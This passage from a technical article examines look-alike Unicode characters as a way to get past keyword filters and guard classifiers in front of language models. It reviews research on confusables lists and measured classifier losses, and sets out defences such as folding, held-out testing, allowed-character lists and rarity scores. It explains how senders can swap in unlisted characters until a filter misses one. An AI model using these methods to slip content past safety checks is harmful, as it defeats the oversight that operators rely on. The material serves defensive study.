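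Suzuki and colleagues also looked for imitations of 10,000 popular .com names among about 955,000 registered names with international characters. They found 436 using the confusables table and 3,110 using ShamFinder's list. Some of these are innocent, such as perú.com, which spells the country's name correctly in Spanish. A blocklist of malicious sites, which is a better indication of actual abuse, included 28 of the names found with the table and 222 of those found with ShamFinder's list. Accented letters may account for many of the extra names, but fraudsters evidently also used characters outside the table.

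Deng and colleagues had few reliable examples of look-alikes to train on, so they assumed that two characters chosen at random look different, which is nearly always true. The network learned to give similar numerical descriptions to the same character in different fonts, and dissimilar descriptions to different characters. They then treated two characters with very similar descriptions as candidate look-alikes.

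The network correctly classified about 90% of 2,000 test pairs, half of them look-alikes from the confusables table. The full set of 116,294 characters forms about 6.8 billion pairs. Even if the network wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would produce about 6,800 false pairs, and a test with 1,000 unlike pairs is too small to detect an error rate that low. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.93 by hand and acknowledge some false positives among the 8,452 characters. They had no experts or survey participants check the list, so the figure is best read as a count of candidates.

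### How many of the 793 are real

The figure of 793 in the title of paultendo's article is the number of look-alike pairs, although the title calls them characters. Some characters appear in more than one pair because they resemble more than one Latin letter, and a later article puts the number of distinct characters at about 500.

The software drew each character, scaled it to fit a 48 × 48 pixel square, and gave each pair a similarity score, where 1 means identical. About two thirds of the pairs (526) scored between 0.7 and 0.8, just above the cut-off, and only 21 scored 0.95 or more. Nearly half (377) involve l, i or j. Many writing systems have a sign that is little more than a vertical line, which can resemble a lowercase l.

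Resizing characters to fill the same square creates some false matches, because a wide character and a narrow one can then have the same shape, although nobody would confuse them in a line of text. In *When shape similarity lies*, paultendo remeasured the characters at their natural size. In 154 of the 793 pairs (19.4%), one character was more than twice as wide or as tall as the other. The same was true of 5.2% of the pairs already in the confusables table, whose human compilers presumably noticed most differences in size.

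Many high scores also depend on an unusual combination of fonts. For a character that only a specialised font contains, the software searched 74 versions of the Latin letter and scored the one that seemed closest. Of the 20 highest-scoring pairs, 16 compare characters in different fonts, and 15 of those use the Mac font Skia for the Latin letter. Screens do mix fonts when a font lacks a character, but few people read messages in Skia.

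A filter that applies NFKC normalization needs no new entry for at least one of the look-alikes found, a mathematical version of the letter m, because NFKC turns it into an ordinary m.

Other features of the search make the count too low. The software could not examine 10,762 of the 23,317 candidates because paultendo's computer had no font for them. It compared the rest only with lowercase letters and digits, but keyword rules usually ignore case, so a look-alike of a capital letter can defeat them just as well.

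The objections about size and fonts also matter less for a language model than for a human reader, because the model receives only code points. Removing the 154 mismatched pairs gives a better estimate of how many characters could deceive a person, but finding out how many a model would read as Latin letters requires testing the model.

paultendo explains the gaps by saying that the table's scope is "NFKC-based" and that it does not derive from visual comparison. The standard's account of font scans and volunteers contradicts this. So does the entry for Cyrillic а, a letter that NFKC leaves unchanged. In an earlier article, paultendo had correctly described the table as a record of visual resemblance. The real explanation is probably simpler: the compilers looked mainly at characters suitable for names.

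### Other scripts and combinations of letters

The first scan left out Chinese characters, Korean syllables, hieroglyphs and other large sets. *28 CJK and Hangul characters look like Latin letters* reports paultendo's second scan, which covered 122,862 of these characters and found 69 similar pairs. The pairs involved only 28 of the characters, nearly all of them simple lines, circles or crosses. None of the 11,172 Korean syllables resembled a Latin letter or digit, so the thousands of Korean entries in ShamFinder's list must mostly be Korean syllables that resemble each other.

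This is reassuring about dense characters, but 59% of the candidates had no font. Size is also a bigger problem here, as 30 of the 69 pairs fail paultendo's later check. The article then adds the 28 characters to the earlier 793 and reports 821 new look-alike characters. But the 793 are pairs, so the sum should be closer to 530.

Even that figure may be too high. In *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, paultendo writes that the confusables table already maps two of the 28 characters, a Korean vowel sign and a Chinese stroke, to Latin ones. The article's count of 248 uncovered pairs between non-Latin scripts is also too high, at least for software that compares skeletons. One of its main examples is the resemblance between the Thai and Devanagari zeros, but according to the article, the table replaces both with the same Latin character. Their skeletons are therefore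 equal, and the standard does count them as confusable.

*"oy" is ѹ* reports the largest number, 571,753 distinct pairs. In it, paultendo compared all 676 two-letter combinations of lowercase Latin letters with about 133,000 single characters. The software measured the distance between their outlines in 245 fonts and accepted any distance below 15.

Most of the pairs the software found are not useful. It recorded 1.54 million matches in individual fonts, and about 91% of these have a distance above 7, a range that paultendo calls "mostly noise". One narrow font produced 30,056 matches, but only 46 of them had a distance below 2. Requiring a pair to appear in at least three fonts with an average distance below 5 reduces the number of pairs from 571,753 to 322.

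paultendo also argues that no detection system checks combinations of letters at this level of detail. But the confusables table already has 2,103 entries that replace one character with several, and any complete skeleton function applies them.

Even the 322 stricter matches would cause problems as table entries. For example, one old Cyrillic letter looks like o and y side by side, and in Helvetica the outlines are identical. The stricter list also matches this letter with "ey", "cy", "ay" and "uy". If someone added all five matches to a skeleton table, the five combinations would be treated as equal to one another because they all match the same letter. "Boy", "bay" and "buy" would then have the same skeleton, and a rule against any one of them would block all three.

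### What version 18.0 added

paultendo submitted several look-alike pairs to the Unicode Consortium, which accepts suggestions from the public. One pair is o and a Georgian letter that resembles it in a few fonts. *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names* describes a gap at three levels: Georgian domain names may contain the letter, the registry rules do not link it to any look-alike, and version 17.0 of the confusables table has no entry for it.

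Version 18.0 may have closed this gap. In its notes for reviewers, the Unicode Consortium mentions additions from "a large backlog of public contributions", with an emphasis on pairs in which at least one character is allowed in names, as the Georgian letter is. But the notes don't identify the contributions, so it is unclear whether they included any of paultendo's finds. An operator concerned about a particular character has to look it up in the released file.

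According to the notes, the Unicode Consortium incorporated only parts of the backlog. Some suggested look-alikes were therefore still waiting when the version came out, and more have arrived since. In response to feedback from late September 2026, the consortium decided to add eight pairs and one group of three similar Chinese characters to a future version.

The Georgian example comes from a scan that first produced 249,976 pairs. To reduce these to 102, paultendo removed characters that domain names do not allow, compared only different scripts and required a closer resemblance. Most of the remaining pairs were already known, so the table seems fairly complete for its original purpose, though not for free text.

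### Why one unlisted letter is enough

A list can cover most look-alikes and still miss most of the altered spellings of a word. Suppose each letter of a six-letter word has six look-alikes, and the list contains five of the six, or 83%.

Each of the word's six letters can appear as itself or as any of six look-alikes, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 spellings. The filter lists only five of the six look-alikes for each letter, so it can restore at most 6⁶ = 46,656 spellings. The other 70,993, about 60%, contain at least one unlisted character.

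More generally, if a word has n letters, each with k look-alikes of which m are on the list, the share of spellings that the filter misses is

1 − ((m + 1) / (k + 1))ⁿ

The share grows quickly with the length of the word or phrase:

| Look-alikes listed for each letter | 3 letters | 6 letters | 12 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 (50%) | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 6 (83%) | 37% | 60% | 84% |
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 14% | 25% | 44% |

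These numbers apply to a sender who picks at random from all the spellings. Real senders don't do this, and many change only one letter. The six-letter example has 36 such spellings, and only six of them (17%) use an unlisted character. Accidental substitutions, such as a Russian speaker's keyboard slips, are easier still to catch because they nearly always involve common letters that the table covers.

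A sender who is trying to get past the filter can try another character whenever one fails, and a single unlisted character is enough to defeat an exact match. Raising coverage from 83% to 95% may make this search longer, but it does not prevent it. Average coverage is therefore a good measure of how a list handles accidental substitutions but a poor one of how it handles deliberate evasion.

### Whether the model can use the gap

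The calculation counts every unlisted look-alike as a way past the filter, but the characters missing from the table tend to be rare, and the model may not recognise some of them. The gaps are therefore smaller, though probably still too large to ignore. Suppose that each of the six letters has one unlisted look-alike, and that the model has a one in five chance of reading a word that contains it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one look-alike works is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. With a one in two chance, it is about 98%. The chances are invented, but they show that a gap can remain even if the model usually fails to read an unlisted look-alike. Context can also help the model read an unfamiliar character, as it may have done with the fourteen unlisted look-alikes in paultendo's contracts.

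Rare characters also stand out. A Gothic letter in an English word rarely has an innocent explanation, so a script check can flag most obscure scripts with few false alarms. The unlisted look-alikes it misses include Latin characters, such as some phonetic signs and rare letters. At least 107 of confusable-vision's 793 pairs involved such characters and came from ordinary Latin fonts. These are probably the most valuable additions to a list for a filter that already checks scripts.

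### Why a longer list is still closed

An operator could combine the confusables table with the results of all three searches. The combined list would catch more substitutions, but it would still have the searches' limits. In paultendo's first two scans, 83,765 of the 146,179 candidates (57%) had no font and received no score. A filter based on the results would treat those characters the same as characters the software had examined and found harmless.

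More fonts would reduce that number, but every search also needs a similarity threshold. confusable-vision found 34,522 pairs with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, which paultendo describes as somewhat similar. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make the list about 45 times as long. Some of the added characters would be ones a model can read, but many would merge letters that people use for different purposes, and because matches are transitive, these errors would spread to other letters.

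A finite table of look-alike characters can cover infinitely many strings, because a filter can apply it letter by letter. Such a table misses resemblances that exist only between whole sequences, such as the two spellings of "shri". Deng and colleagues argue that a complete list of confusable strings is impossible because there are infinitely many strings. Their argument applies to these whole-sequence resemblances, since nobody can check every sequence in advance.

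An automatic search makes updates easier. Suzuki and colleagues designed ShamFinder so that anyone could run it again when Unicode adds characters or a new font becomes available. The operator still has to run it, check the results and install the new list, and until then the filter lets the new characters through. Changing the language model can also open gaps, even when Unicode stays the same.

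Whether a list is closed therefore depends on how the filter treats characters that aren't on the list, not on the list's length. An operator can change this default by checking unexpected characters more closely instead of letting them pass.

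## Trained classifiers and the effect of folding look-alikes first

A guard classifier estimates from the whole message whether the text belongs to a forbidden category, rather than comparing words with stored spellings, so it can still reach the right answer when it misreads one word. But nearly all its training examples use ordinary spelling, and look-alike letters change the tokens on which its estimate depends. Folding look-alikes into ordinary letters first restores the familiar tokens, but only for characters on the operator's list.

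### Why rare tokens mislead a classifier

The classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embeddings into a score. Training adjusts the embeddings, and a common word appears so often that its embedding becomes a useful clue to the right category. If a Cyrillic letter breaks the word into fragments, those fragments may never have appeared together, so training has done little to make them score like the whole word. The same problem affects large language models, but they train on far more text, including a good deal of damaged text. A small classifier can therefore misclassify a message that the larger model behind it interprets easily.

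*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tests how much of the loss comes from tokenisation. Replacing a single character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. The researchers then trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Three split words into pieces, and the fourth, CANINE, handles every character as a separate unit. With character errors in the text, CANINE kept 70% of its normal performance and the other three kept 49% to 55%. Missing words affected all four about equally. Tokenisation thus explains much of the damage but not all, since CANINE also lost 30%. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly found that typing errors tend to do more harm with tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens than with those that use smaller pieces.

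### How many replaced letters it takes

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, published in October 2026, Creanga and Dinu measured the loss at several rates of substitution. They tested a detector built on RoBERTa, a general text model that developers often adapt into classifiers. The detector labels text as human-written or machine-written, so it is not a safety filter. It recognised all the machine-written samples in their original spelling, but missed many once look-alikes replaced some of the letters:

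| Substitution rate | Average replacements per text | Samples missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

The loss levels off at a replacement rate of about 20%. The detector's scores, which run from 0 for human to 1 for machine, suggest why. At the 20% rate, the average score was 0.59 and the detector still caught 59% of the samples. The two figures match almost as closely at all the other rates, which suggests that nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. Apparently, a few replacements are enough to make the detector mislabel some texts, and it keeps labeling others correctly however many letters change.

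The same detector labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written, so it may have labelled some of the damaged samples correctly only because it leans heavily towards that answer.

Altered words seem to reach such detectors as rare tokens rather than unknown ones. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, counted the tokens in altered text for three models of this type, including RoBERTa. They found no unknown tokens, but three to four times as many tokens in total as in the original text.

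The percentages in the table would not carry over to a safety filter. A detector of machine-written text relies on style, which is spread over the whole passage. A safety decision may depend on one or two words, so a single replacement in one of them could change it, while sixty replacements elsewhere might make no difference.

Look-alikes can also cause false alarms. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, substituted look-alikes in both human-written and machine-written texts, then ran them through nine detectors, each set to flag about 1% of ordinary human texts. Two detectors flagged about 70% of the altered human texts, while two others flagged none of them and almost none of the altered machine-written texts. An operator who tests only on altered harmful messages could mistake a guard classifier that flags everything unusual for an accurate one, because it would catch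 all of those messages.

Folding removed most of the loss in Creanga and Dinu's experiment. NFKC alone left the share of missed samples at 41%, as expected for Cyrillic letters. A lookup table of common look-alikes reduced it to 2%.

### Folding before training or before use

A developer can fold the text a classifier trains on, the text it later classifies, or both. Mady and colleagues tested whether it is safest to treat both the same way, using DeBERTa-ConPara, another detector of machine-written text.

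Their normalisation replaces look-alikes, deletes accents and invisible characters, and collapses repeated spaces. They either applied it or left the text raw at each of the two stages. They also built every version with and without a component that measures 30 features of the text, such as its vocabulary and punctuation, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

The test data came from *RAID* (2024), a benchmark that contains the same texts in several altered versions. Its look-alike version replaces every letter for which the benchmark has a substitute, using only characters that an untrained eye cannot tell from the original. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each configuration detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. "All" covers the unaltered texts and every type of alteration.

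| Training text | Text to classify | All, no features | Look-alikes, no features | All, with features | Look-alikes, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw | raw | 93.8 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 89.7 |
| raw | normalised | 96.6 | 97.0 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| normalised | raw | 79.5 | 11.0 | 75.6 | 32.8 |
| normalised | normalised | 94.5 | 95.4 | 87.5 | 88.8 |

The classifier did best when trained on raw text and given normalised input, and the extra features made every version worse. The figures in the third row are low because the classifier trained on almost no examples with look-alikes, so it failed on raw input that contained them. Normalisation had removed the look-alikes, invisible characters and extra spaces from each altered text, making it identical to the original, and the researchers' software discarded it as a duplicate. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained,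 a loss of 35.4%.

Mady and colleagues emphasise that the detection of look-alike text rose from 11.05% to 96.98% (11.0 and 97.0 in the table). These figures come from two different classifiers. The first was trained on normalised text and given raw input, while the second was trained on raw text and given normalised input. Because both the training text and the input changed, the increase does not measure the effect of folding the input.

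In the table, folding the input raised the detection rate from 11.0% to 95.4% for the classifier trained on normalised text, and from 85.8% to 97.0% for the classifier trained on raw text. An operator whose classifier has already trained on altered text should expect a gain closer to the smaller one. Either raw training text or folded input achieves most of the improvement without the other.

The comparisons within each pair are also the most reliable, because they change only the input to a single trained classifier. Comparisons between classifiers are less certain. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times with different random starting points, its overall detection rate varied by 10.7 percentage points. The best configuration's two-point lead over the one that normalised both stages could therefore be chance.

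Folding the input lowered the best configuration's detection rate by only 0.09 to 0.24 points for nine of the twelve categories of text, and it made almost no difference on benchmarks without altered characters. It also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that the researchers had not trained, which judges a text by how predictable its words are to a language model. Given one machine-written text with look-alikes and one human text, Fast-DetectGPT correctly identified the machine-written one 68% of the time on raw input and 87% after folding. An operator can therefore add folding to a ready-made classifier without access to its training.

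Developers should keep altered examples in the training data and fold only the input. They should alter harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If look-alikes appeared only in the harmful examples, the classifier could learn to treat any Greek letter in an English word as a sign of harm and flag messages about TNFα.

### Folding into ordinary spelling

A keyword rule can work with strange spellings as long as the blocked word and the message are converted the same way. A classifier has no list of blocked words to convert. If it was trained on ordinary English, "rnodern cornputer", the complete skeleton of "modern computer", is as unlike its training data as a word with a Cyrillic letter, so a complete skeleton is a poor input.

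Folding look-alikes first can change ordinary text and make detectors raise more false alarms. Shill and Nandi compared a short table of 47 look-alikes, which they had compiled themselves, with a long one of 1,861 entries from the Unicode confusables table. The short table changed 2.8% of the unaltered texts from *RAID*, and the long one changed 15.3%. Four of the nine detectors raised more false alarms on ordinary human text after processing with the long table, but none did with the short one.

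A classifier therefore needs a table that turns each look-alike into the letter a writer would normally have used and leaves ordinary English letters and digits alone. A filter that also handles Russian or Greek should fold only words that mix scripts, because a fully folded Russian sentence would also be unfamiliar to the classifier. An operator can also run the classifier on both the original and the folded text and use the higher score. This protects against bad folding, but it doubles the computation and will cause more false alarms unless the operator also raises the threshold.

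### A safety classifier in Polish

In their August 2026 report, *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski tested folding on a safety classifier of the same name. Baszta labels Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It has 124 million parameters, so it is far smaller than the language models it might protect.

The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and measured the classifier's macro F1. For each of the five categories, this measure combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flags that are right, then averages the results across categories. A perfect score is 1, and the classifier scored 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The researchers also counted how many of its decisions changed when the prompts were altered.

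| Alteration | Macro F1, before → after repair | Changed decisions, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 → 0.496 | 5.5% → 0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 → 0.471 | 7.1% → 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 → 0.485 | 10.0% → 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 → 0.476 | 14.6% → 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 → 0.486 | 2.6% → 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 → 0.426 | 12.4% → 7.8% |
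| Average | 0.405 → 0.473 | 8.7% → 3.0% |

Folding is only partly responsible for the averages, because the repair step also closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. Only the first row isolates look-alikes, which did less damage than any other alteration except missing accents. This may be partly because the developers had already included look-alikes in the training data, which would fit the results for DeBERTa-ConPara trained on raw text.

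The macro F1 figures are also imprecise. Only four of the 520 prompts counted as vulgar, yet vulgarity makes up a fifth of the average. If the classifier went from finding all four to finding three, with no false alarms either time, the average would fall by about 0.03, which is more than the whole drop from look-alikes. The count of changed decisions is steadier because it covers 2,600 decisions, five for each prompt. Look-alikes changed about 143 of them.

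All 520 prompts were harmful, so the experiment could not show whether the repair step causes false alarms on harmless Polish text.

More importantly, Górski and colleagues call their test "a partly closed loop" because they generated the alterations themselves, and three of the six, including look-alikes, were also in the training data. They say the test does not show how the defence would fare against someone who adapts to it. When folding restores the exact original text, the classifier must give the same answers as before, so the zero in the first row confirms only that the folding code reversed the substitutions. It does not measure how the defence handles characters that the test left out.

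### Near-perfect accuracy on familiar alterations

High accuracy without folding can be misleading for a similar reason. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three classifiers to sort prompts into four groups: clean sentences, sentences with an instruction added at the beginning, sentences with one added at the end, and obfuscated prompts. The obfuscated prompts combined look-alikes with invisible characters, emoji and stray punctuation. All three classifiers were about 99% accurate.

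Mashaido and Das then looked at how one of the classifiers represents a prompt just before assigning it to a group. Each prompt is a point in a many-dimensional space, and prompts that the classifier treats alike lie close together. The distance between a clean prompt and an obfuscated one was 24.34 on average, but the smallest was 1.02. Two clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average, so at least one obfuscated prompt was closer to a clean prompt than clean prompts were, on average, to each other.

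They conclude that the classifier is fragile despite its accuracy, and that obfuscated prompts can slip in among the clean ones without causing errors. The evidence is weak because a minimum depends on a single pair, and thousands of prompts in each group make millions of pairs. The random changes may have left a few prompts almost unaltered, and those would resemble clean text.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how many obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones. The distances between clean and obfuscated prompts had a standard deviation of 4.51, which is about what would result if 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest were about 25 away. Obfuscated prompts made up a quarter of the data, so that 4% would be about 1% of all prompts. The classifier's error rate was similar, at 0.7%, so these may be the prompts it misclassified, in which case the accuracy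 figure already includes them.

The study supports a narrower claim, because the classifiers were trained and tested on sentences built from the same templates and altered by the same program. Their 99% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a character that the program never used. The distances come from the same prompts, so they do not show this either.

### Why a test can miss the gaps in a list

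If a test uses only the look-alikes on a filter's list, folding will restore every message as long as the software works, however many other look-alikes the list omits. The DeBERTa-ConPara results have nearly the same weakness. After normalisation, the best configuration detected look-alike texts at the same rate as unaltered ones, 96.98%, which Mady and colleagues describe as eliminating the attack. This result holds for the substitutes in *RAID*, most of which are Cyrillic. The 85.8% result for raw training without folding used the same characters in training and testing, so it does not show whether the classifier learned to handle look-alikes in general or only those characters.

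Shill and Nandi's work includes an accidental test on unfamiliar characters. They compiled their 47 entries to cover the substitutes in *RAID*, then applied the same table to DetectRL, a benchmark whose creators had chosen their look-alikes independently:

| Table | Entries | Substitutions reversed in *RAID* | Substitutions reversed in DetectRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short table | 47 | 99.3% | 61.8% |
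| Unicode entries | 1,861 | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The two tables looked equally good on *RAID*, but on DetectRL the short table left more than a third of the substituted characters in place. The experiment cannot show how much this harmed detection, because DetectRL's alteration also swaps whole words.

The short table was built for *RAID*, but it lists only one of the two look-alikes that *RAID* uses for capital I. As a result, folding restored only 31% of the altered documents exactly, although detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. A classifier can tolerate an occasional leftover look-alike in a long document, but a keyword rule would still miss any blocked word that contained one.

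### A test with held-out characters

A fairer test uses some look-alikes that the defence has never encountered. The operator has to choose them before building the filter, and keep them out of both the folding table and the classifier's training data:

1. Collect look-alikes from several sources and divide them at random into five groups. Keep the capital and small forms of a letter in the same group.
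2. Set one group aside. Build the folding table, and any altered training examples, from the other four.
3. Take a set of test messages and make three versions of each: unaltered, altered with listed characters, and altered with held-out characters. Replace the same letters in both altered versions, so that only the choice of character differs.
4. Do the same with harmless messages, and add ordinary multilingual and scientific text.
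5. Set the classifier's threshold on unaltered text and leave it there. Run every version with and without folding.
6. Repeat the procedure until each group has been the held-out one.

The test messages can use harmless topics in place of harmful content, because a classifier that sorts messages about payments from messages about gardening will lose accuracy through the same mechanism.

The following invented results show how to read such a test. Each figure is the percentage of messages that the classifier identifies correctly.

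| Version | Without folding | With folding |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 92% |
| Listed look-alikes | 60% | 92% |
| Held-out look-alikes | 60% | 60% |

Here all the protection comes from the list. If the operator added altered examples to the training data and the bottom row rose to 75%, the classifier would have learned something that also applies to characters not in those examples. A single average over listed and held-out characters would hide this difference, so the operator should report the two results separately.

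The number of characters matters more than the number of messages. A test with ten held-out look-alikes in 1,000 messages still samples only ten characters, and one that happens to be easy to read will affect 100 results. The five groups help because every collected character is held out in turn.

Even this test probably gives too optimistic a result if all the characters come from the confusables table, because characters missing from the table tend to be rarer than those in it. Holding out a whole script at a time makes the test harder. The operator can also take held-out characters from a list compiled by another method, such as the one by Suzuki and colleagues.

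The human ratings behind such a list are only a rough guide to what a language model can read. In that study, participants most often judged three pairs from Unicode's own table, look-alikes for u and y, to be "very distinct", but a model might still read such letters correctly. The operator should therefore also give the altered messages to the protected model, and separately count those that the model understands but the classifier gets wrong.

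The held-out characters are no longer a fair test once the operator uses the results to improve the filter. Adding the missed characters to the table is sensible, but the next test then needs new held-out characters.

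## Checks that do not depend on a list of look-alikes

Adding a missed character to a folding table closes only that gap. A filter can instead look for unexpected characters, ignore the strange character and compare the rest of the word, or use a language model to interpret the message. None of these checks requires a list of which letter each character resembles.

### Allowed characters

Under an allowed-character policy, the operator lists the characters its users normally write, and the filter sends any message containing another character for a closer check. If the list omits a character that users normally write, the result is a false alarm rather than a missed look-alike.

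Unicode publishes data that can serve as a starting point. A property called Identifier_Status labels each character as Allowed or Restricted in names, and Identifier_Type gives the reason, such as Obsolete or Technical. The Unicode security standard gives a formula for adapting these labels:

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

Here C is the set of characters that a system's own rules accept, and Exception contains the characters it keeps regardless of their label. Exceptions can come from CLDR, Unicode's database of language conventions, which lists the usual letters of each language. The standard also mentions warnings and appeals as alternatives to refusing a name outright.

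The data are too strict for prose, because sentences use many characters that names don't. In "What is 3 × 5?", the spaces, the multiplication sign and the question mark are all Restricted. The data are also too permissive for text in a single language. Cyrillic а is Allowed because Russian names need it, so "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic а contains only Allowed characters.

The operator should therefore start from the letters of its users' languages, then add spaces, punctuation, digits, common symbols and emoji. A list for English alone catches the Cyrillic а. It also catches phonetic signs and rare Latin letters, which the mixed-script test misses. A list for English and Russian accepts the Cyrillic а everywhere, so it also needs the mixed-script test. The policy therefore gets weaker with each language the service supports.

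Foreign names cause many of the false alarms. The ř in "Dvořák" is not an English letter, but the filter can avoid flagging it by first separating accents from letters, then accepting any accent on an expected letter. Looking up each character takes almost no time, so the main extra work is checking innocent messages more closely.

Compilatio, which sells plagiarism software to teachers, describes a similar check that flags characters that do not match a document's language. The software's report gives the percentage of unrecognised language. A teacher can read a flagged passage and ask the student about it, but a chatbot operator needs an automatic next step.

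### Wildcard matching

A filter can put the wildcard in a keyword rule wherever an unexpected character appears in the message. If the rule's author had to guess which letter someone would replace, the wildcard would be of little use.

Suppose both a's in "paypal" are look-alikes missing from the folding table. The word still contains ordinary Latin letters, so the filter replaces each unexpected character with a question mark, which gives "p?yp?l". It then searches for six-letter blocked words with p, y, p and l in those positions, and finds "paypal".

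The number of other words that fit depends on how many letters remain:

| Pattern | Known letters | Common English words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| p?yp?l | 4 | none, apart from the blocked name |
| s?ope | 4 | scope, slope |
| s?o?e | 3 | at least 18, including scope, score, smoke, stone and store |
| ????? | 0 | every five-letter word |

If the operator has blocked "scope", the word "store" could therefore cause a false match, but only if it has been altered. The filter never turns an unaltered "store" into a pattern, because it contains no unexpected characters.

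A rough calculation can help set the minimum number of known letters. Two letters drawn at random from English text are the same about 6.6% of the time, so three known letters would match a given blocked word of the right length with a probability of 0.066³, or about 0.03%. Against 1,000 blocked words of that length, an altered innocent word would produce 0.29 false matches on average. With four known letters, the average falls to 0.02. The real figures will be higher because English words share common patterns, but four letters is a reasonable minimum for a long list. This minimum also prevents short scientific terms such as Δx from matching anything.

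This check fails if a word is entirely in another script, since no known letters remain. It also misses a single character that stands for two letters, because the lengths differ. It misses "Circ1e" too, because 1 is an expected character.

The closest published method comes from plagiarism detection. Alvi, Stevenson and Clough (2017), in *Plagiarism Detection in Texts Obfuscated with Homoglyphs*, compared words of equal length using the score

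similarity = 1 − (number of differing positions / length)

With two replaced letters, "paypal" scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The researchers tested this score on 5,185 pairs of documents, many containing look-alikes, and got the best results by treating words that scored at least 0.45 as the same. At that threshold, their overall measure, which combines precision and recall with a penalty for fragmented matches, was 0.644. Replacing look-alikes using the confusables table scored 0.670, so a method with no information about character shapes did almost as well.

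That threshold would be far too low for a keyword rule, because "store" and "scope" score 0.6 even in ordinary spelling. Alvi and colleagues could tolerate such matches because they looked for sequences of three matching words, while a keyword rule often has only one word to compare. Wildcard matching is stricter because every ordinary letter has to match.

### Rarity scores

A rarity score measures how surprising a character is after the one before it. If a program has learned from a large collection of text that character c follows character b with probability P(c | b), the surprise in bits is

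s = −log₂ P(c | b)

Suppose the letter after a Latin p is a Latin a one time in eight and a Cyrillic а one time in ten million. These invented probabilities give scores of 3 and about 23 bits. A character that never appeared in the training text scores even higher, so a look-alike stands out even if it is not on a list. The α in TNFα would also score high, unless the program had been trained on biology papers.

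*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a measure that needs less computation, the average number of characters per token. The average falls when unusual text breaks into short tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser split a 613-character passage from a speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher moved each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The protected model has to tokenise the message anyway, so the check adds almost no delay if the filter can use the same tokens.

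The researchers tested about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, made with ciphers, encodings, reversed text and digits in place of letters. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokeniser, the filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, did not clearly separate the groups by itself when calculated with three small language models.

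These accuracies are less reassuring for a service that receives few disguised messages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the filter's accuracy was 99.6% for each of four very different disguises, which suggests that nearly all its errors were false alarms on ordinary prompts. Each comparison had about as many ordinary prompts as disguised ones, so an overall error of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts, or 8,000 in a million.

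Zychlinski and Kainan did not test look-alikes from other scripts, but paultendo's token counts for the consultant's contract give an idea of the result. If the original averaged 4.8 characters per token, the version with 16 altered words would average about 4.4, and the version with 57% of its lowercase letters replaced would average about 0.9. The filter would catch the heavily altered version and miss the one with 16 altered words.

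Averaging token length over a few tokens at a time can reveal a single altered word, but it would also raise more false alarms, because formulas, code and part numbers break into short tokens too. Chinese and Arabic text causes a similar problem. The researchers propose using GPT-2's older tokeniser to recognise such languages, but they do not cover disguised text in those languages.

### Reading the shape

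A filter can draw the message as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it back into text. If the font draws Cyrillic а and Latin a identically, an OCR program set to English should convert "paypal" written with Cyrillic а into all Latin letters. The researchers who extended lists of look-alikes also compared images, but they did so in advance, while this filter processes each message as it arrives.

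OCR has difficulty when users write in two alphabets, because the image does not show which code point the writer chose. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) studied scanned reports in Uzbek, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Letters from the wrong alphabet were almost five times as frequent on pages that mixed the two as on pages in one script. In 32 of the 359 cases examined, the OCR program had put a whole word in the wrong alphabet. Setting the program to English would avoid the choice between alphabets, but it would turn the Russian "сор" (litter) into "cop", as folding does.

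OCR also makes ordinary reading mistakes. The program in that study made 5.8 errors per 100 characters. At that rate, it would read a six-letter word correctly about 70% of the time (0.942⁶). A filter can draw cleaner images than these scans. At one error per 100 characters, the figure would be 94%.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) tested pattern rules on text that OCR had read from 480 artificial screenshots. The software applies NFKC and folds look-alikes before searching for passwords and personal data. It removed 889 of the 968 items (92%) that were still readable after OCR. On three types of screen held back for testing, it removed 97% of the items but kept only 76% of the words needed for the user's task. The results show that rules can work on OCR output, though they also remove some useful text. The test did not measure how well OCR handles look-alikes.

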